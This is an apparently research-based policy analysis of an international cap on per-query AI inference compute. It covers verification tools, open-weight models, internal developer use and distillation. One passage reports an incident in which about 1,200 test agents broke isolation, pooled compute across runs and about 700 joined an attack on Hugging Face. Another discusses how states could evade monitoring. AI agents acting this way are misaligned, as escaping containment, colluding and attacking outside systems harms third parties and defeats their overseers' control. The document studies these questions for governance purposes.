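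Two large reports on verification appeared in July 2025. Baker and colleagues propose six layers that could each verify compliance largely independently: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, introduces "digital perimeters". Cankaya and colleagues build on both reports and describe these perimeters as a way to commit a state to a record of all the traffic in a cluster.

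A perimeter means inspectors don't have to trust every chip, but it fails if data can leave by an unmonitored route. The six layers are more robust because a state that defeats one may still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

The verification layers that rely on people may be the most useful for checking a cap. An engineer who sets up an uncapped service for a government knows about it even if electricity use looks normal. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people take part in the breach and how loyal they are. A secret task on one server might involve only two or three people.

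### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's 2026 survey is the broadest assessment of these tools and rates 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary. Each kind combines one of three levels of resources with one of four roles: developer, deployer, user or someone who retrains the model. The most important kind for a treaty is a deployer with a state's resources, meaning a government or its agent that runs the model itself.

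Of the 20 mechanisms, 17 are rated inadequate against that adversary, mostly because a state can run the model on its own computers, outside the platform the mechanism depends on. The other three, attestation, cryptographic signing and rate limiting, are rated partly adequate.

The rating for rate limiting looks too favorable for a cap. Ansari reasons that a deployer must still use a platform with quotas to reach commercial scale. But a government that wants the answer to one hard problem doesn't need commercial scale, and if it controls the platform, it can change the quota.

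Ansari separately assesses how useful each of the 20 mechanisms would be in an agreement between states. A per-query cap isn't among them, and the closest equivalent is rate limiting. Ansari treats rate limiting as one of the main tools of domestic regulation but only a supporting one in a treaty, because providers would enforce it under national law and a treaty could only coordinate their rules. The main tools for a treaty are attestation, signing, reports of capability tests, monitoring of where inference takes place, and limits on where it may take place.

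These ratings are informed judgements, not test results. Ansari based them on academic papers and four providers' documentation, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use and agreed with Ansari on five. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but a simpler version of the score gave 0.53. The check didn't cover the mechanisms' ratings against adversaries or for treaty use.

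Some ratings also depend on expected progress. Ansari assessed attestation as it might work once providers offered it with their models, so attestation's partial rating against a state applies to a future product. The experiments on power readings and token audits also support the finding that no current tool is adequate, which makes that finding more convincing than the exact ranking.

### What inspection would reveal

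The methods differ greatly in how much a state would have to reveal about its companies, citizens and government, though some of this exposure can be reduced.

| Method | What a state might reveal | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | When customers work and how much compute they use | Replace names with codes |
| Audits of hidden reasoning | Reasoning that competitors could use to train their own models | Show only selected blocks |
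| Recomputation | Prompts, answers, hidden reasoning and the model's weights | Keep them in a sealed facility that reports only the result |
| Attestation | Details of the chips and serving software | Use open designs |
| Network taps | The timing and volume of traffic | Send hashes at a fixed rate |
| Power meters | When the data centre is busy | Report totals over long periods |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Limit questions to the treaty |

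Recomputation carries the greatest risk because it requires the model and the customers' requests to be in one place. The inspecting state might steal them if it controlled the facility, and the inspected state might fake the results if it had control instead. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both states can physically secure, but nobody has yet shown that such a facility would satisfy two rival states.

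Even hashes can leak information. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, or a longer stretch of traffic.

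The rarer the breaches inspectors are looking for, the more private material they need. A check for widespread cheating might use 3,000 requests, and a state could remove a few especially sensitive ones without making the result worthless. To find very rare breaches, inspectors would need millions of requests, and they couldn't let the state remove any, because it could remove the ones that show a breach.

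## Which uses of AI would a cap on hosted models miss?

A cap on hosted models would miss people who run open-weight models themselves, developers who use their own models internally, and governments that keep a model for their own purposes. It would also do little to stop a company from training a stronger model on millions of short answers. Open-weight models are the most serious gap for crime and other private misuse, because anyone can download them. Developers probably have the most compute.

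### Open-weight models

The cap would apply to a company that serves an open-weight model over the internet, as it would to any other provider. But a customer who reaches the cap can download the same weights and continue on a private machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that after release a developer can't monitor such use, ban a user or withdraw the model. People who hold the weights can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

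The size of this gap depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

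The lag in general ability may be shorter. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises an analysis by Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, which finds that most open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a hosted model that was 64 days old. On December 3, Kimi scored 337 and the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Public tests may understate the lag, though. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

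Even six or seven months is less than the delay that a strict cap would impose on hosted models. In the earlier example, a cap of 7 million tokens cut the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from 14 hours to four. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI has estimated, the cap sets the hosted models back by about eight and a half months. An uncapped open-weight model that is six and a half months behind would have a horizon of

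14 ÷ 2^(6.5 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.4 hours

It would therefore outperform the best hosted model under the cap.

This calculation assumes that open-weight models gain as much from a large budget as hosted ones do, which is doubtful. On AISI's 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But the calculation shows that a very low cap would make an older, uncapped model the better choice for a hacker.

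### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a September report by the non-profit Mozilla. One widely used program for running models requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run Kimi K3, and Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more. A service with many customers needs the larger setup, but someone with one long task could probably use just eight chips.

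Assuming each chip rents for $6 an hour, eight would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 for a 24-hour run. That would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. Hosted services are much cheaper because many customers share the chips. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A self-hosting user could get closer to these prices by running many agents at once.

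Smaller models need less equipment but lag further behind. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Open-weight models can already do some dangerous work when given a large budget. An October 2026 Epoch AI report describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much per token as GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys more than 2 billion tokens, about 300 times the 7-million-token cap.

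### Do high running costs make open weights less important?

Ord has argued that inference scaling reduces the importance of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of the developer's training compute for free, but when much of a model's ability comes from inference, they have to pay for that compute on every task. Stolen weights lose value for the same reason.

Ord made this argument without an exception for misuse in the original February 2025 essay. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, claims only that open weights would become "somewhat" less important, and adds that some risks could increase. A person who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions and can spend heavily on each, so more models become good enough to be dangerous.

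A per-query cap is aimed at exactly this kind of user, so Ord's exception matters more here than the general argument.

Falling prices also weaken the general argument. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold using a different average that excludes an outlier. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, show a far slower decline. The price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 in three years, or 3.7-fold a year.

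In Ord's scenario, developers use 100 times as much inference on each task. Falling prices would offset the added cost in about 13 months at Ruiloba Portilla's main rate, and in about three and a half years at Mozilla's. That difference matters less to someone with one dangerous task, who can pay $1,000 today, than to a company planning a service.

Ord's argument still holds for the newest abilities, since developers keep finding uses for larger inference budgets even as older abilities come to need less compute. The newest abilities appear first in hosted models, where a cap would apply, but the cap would protect the public from them only until open-weight models catch up.

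### Developers' own use

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before customers could. Developers never release some models. Employees may use them for legal work or personnel matters, but research on the next generation of AI needs the most compute.

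OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 that would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 100,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, equal to the compute used by 260,000 agent runs of 50 million tokens each. If a task includes everything that follows from the original request, a single research project of this kind could be the largest task in the world. A rule that applied only to customers' requests would not cover it.

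Testing before release also involves very heavy runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A customer-facing cap would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because no customer had made a request. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The model was running with reduced safeguards, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

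An internal cap might have helped somewhat. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some agents tried riskier methods as they reasoned longer. But the agents pooled the computing power of separate runs, so together they could have done more than a limit on each run would suggest. OpenAI could have limited the whole group only if it had known the agents were working together, and it did not establish the link to the attack until July 20.

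Testers need budgets above the customers' cap, so a treaty could allow these larger budgets but require isolated computers, live monitoring and a record of the total compute. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its isolation and internet restrictions and put much more compute into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

### Does EU law reach internal use?

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include a company's own use, and to systems whose output is used in the EU. But it exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as testing before a product reaches the market. The research exemption is a poor fit for a model that drafts a company's contracts, but a better fit for one that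 only helps to build better models. Ansari cites Pistillo as establishing that the Act applies with narrow exceptions, but Pistillo's revised text of May 2026 is less definite.

The Hugging Face attack may lead to a clearer answer. In October, a Commission official said that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had requested information.

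The official's interpretation lets the EU act once a model has caused trouble outside the company, but a cap has to work before then. California's law is clearer about internal use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, but this requirement doesn't limit the compute a company may use.

### Governments and armed forces

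A state is unlikely to accept a cap on its own systems if it can't check that its rivals are keeping to theirs. The heaviest uses are also some of the most valuable to a government, such as finding flaws in an adversary's software or defending its own networks. A country that kept to the cap might not learn that a rival had broken it until a crisis. It would have reason to worry about this, because Ansari found no tool adequate against a state that runs its own models.

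The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear forces for decades, but inspectors and satellites could count missile silos, and a long agent run leaves nothing comparable to count. The EU's AI Act also suggests that governments would exempt military uses from a cap, since it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The 2026 talks between the United States and China did not change this. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control, according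 to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports a more specific commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. It would also allow unlimited inference, since an officer could approve a plan that a model had used a billion tokens to prepare. The reported commitments include no limit on compute and no way to check compliance with one.

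The most likely treaty would therefore apply to commercial services and exempt states' own systems. The exemption would do limited harm if the treaty is meant to stop criminals from using hosted models, provided that governments protect the accounts and weights they hold. But it would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop states from racing to use ever more powerful AI against each other.

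### Turning capped answers into a stronger model

Inference can also produce training data. A developer asks a model to solve many hard problems, checks the answers, and trains a new model on the correct ones. The new model can then solve similar problems with less reasoning or fewer attempts.

Suppose a model solves problems of a certain kind in 1% of attempts, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens. A developer makes 500 attempts at each of 10,000 problems:

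500 × 10,000 = 5 million attempts

5 million × 20,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens

About 50,000 attempts will succeed, and more than 99% of the problems will have at least one correct solution. Every attempt will stay far below a cap of 7 million tokens. If training on these solutions raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, a customer under the same cap will need about two attempts to get a correct solution, rather than about a hundred.

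The process can be repeated, and Ord's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In each round, the program searched through possible moves, which made it play better than its neural network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, so the next search started from a higher level. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Training had moved much of the skill that once required search into the program's weights.

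Repeated rounds are less certain to work as well for language models, because a game of Go has a clear winner and much other work has no such test. Ord warns that progress might level off quickly or require larger models at each step, and noted in October 2025 that no lab had yet been seen to succeed with this method. Ruiloba Portilla calls the later evidence circumstantial. Cheap inference has made the conditions right for such a loop, but public data can't show whether companies are running one. A single round requires weaker assumptions, and the 2026 distillation campaigns show that rivals consider ordinary answers from a strong model worth collecting by the million.

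A limit on training would deal with this better than a per-query cap. Generating the 100 billion tokens in the example with a model that has 100 billion active weights takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors counted the compute that produced the data, this would be a fifth of the total that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement allows for further training of an existing model. Ord says the EU's threshold does count inference used in training. Counting is harder when one company buys the answers from another, because the compute appears in the seller's records and the training in the buyer's.

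### Where heavy users would go

A cap gives some customers a reason to move to an open-weight model or to a provider outside the agreement. No country has tried one, so there is no direct evidence of how many would move, but other restrictions have had this effect. When Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, it turned to closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the company used an open-weight GLM model instead.

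ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks. Only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and nobody can predict which other organisation will be attacked next. For most countries and companies, building their defences on open-weight models may be the only realistic choice for now.

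Many customers already find it easy to switch models. @IT cites a report that Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and low prices explain much of the change, so the figure is weak evidence of how a typical bank or hospital would respond to a cap.

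New providers could also set up outside the agreement fairly quickly. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one huge data centre, which makes it harder to control through export rules or by watching large sites. A small provider in a non-member country could buy a few servers, load an open-weight model and advertise that it has no cap.

The argument for a cap despite these gaps is that most customers use a few companies. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantial providers of closed models. The Linux Foundation found that closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Mozilla reported in 2026 that 73% of large companies used closed models and 57% used open ones. Many companies use both. Running a model privately also means taking responsibility for hardware, updates and security.

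These figures overstate how much of the dangerous use a cap would cover. Someone who asks for help with an email will never reach the limit and has no reason to leave hosted models. The users most likely to leave are the ones the cap is meant to restrain, those whose tasks benefit from tens of millions of tokens. Switching sets them back several months of progress, but as the hacking example shows, a low cap might set them back further.

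Some misusers would stay on hosted models because they lack the skill to run a large model themselves or don't plan far enough ahead. A cap on the newest hosted models would delay the rest until open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Setting higher limits for vetted defenders would make that period more useful. At the current lag in hacking, the period would last about half a year for each new level of ability.

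A treaty could lengthen it only if China took part. According to the analysis @IT reports, almost all of the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese. The United States hasn't settled its approach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones. It also reports that within days of the government threatening action in July, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models.

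If the two countries did agree, they could require developers to test a model at very large budgets before publishing its weights, because no cap can limit the budgets people use after they download it. That rule would apply only to new models, and nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 already downloaded.
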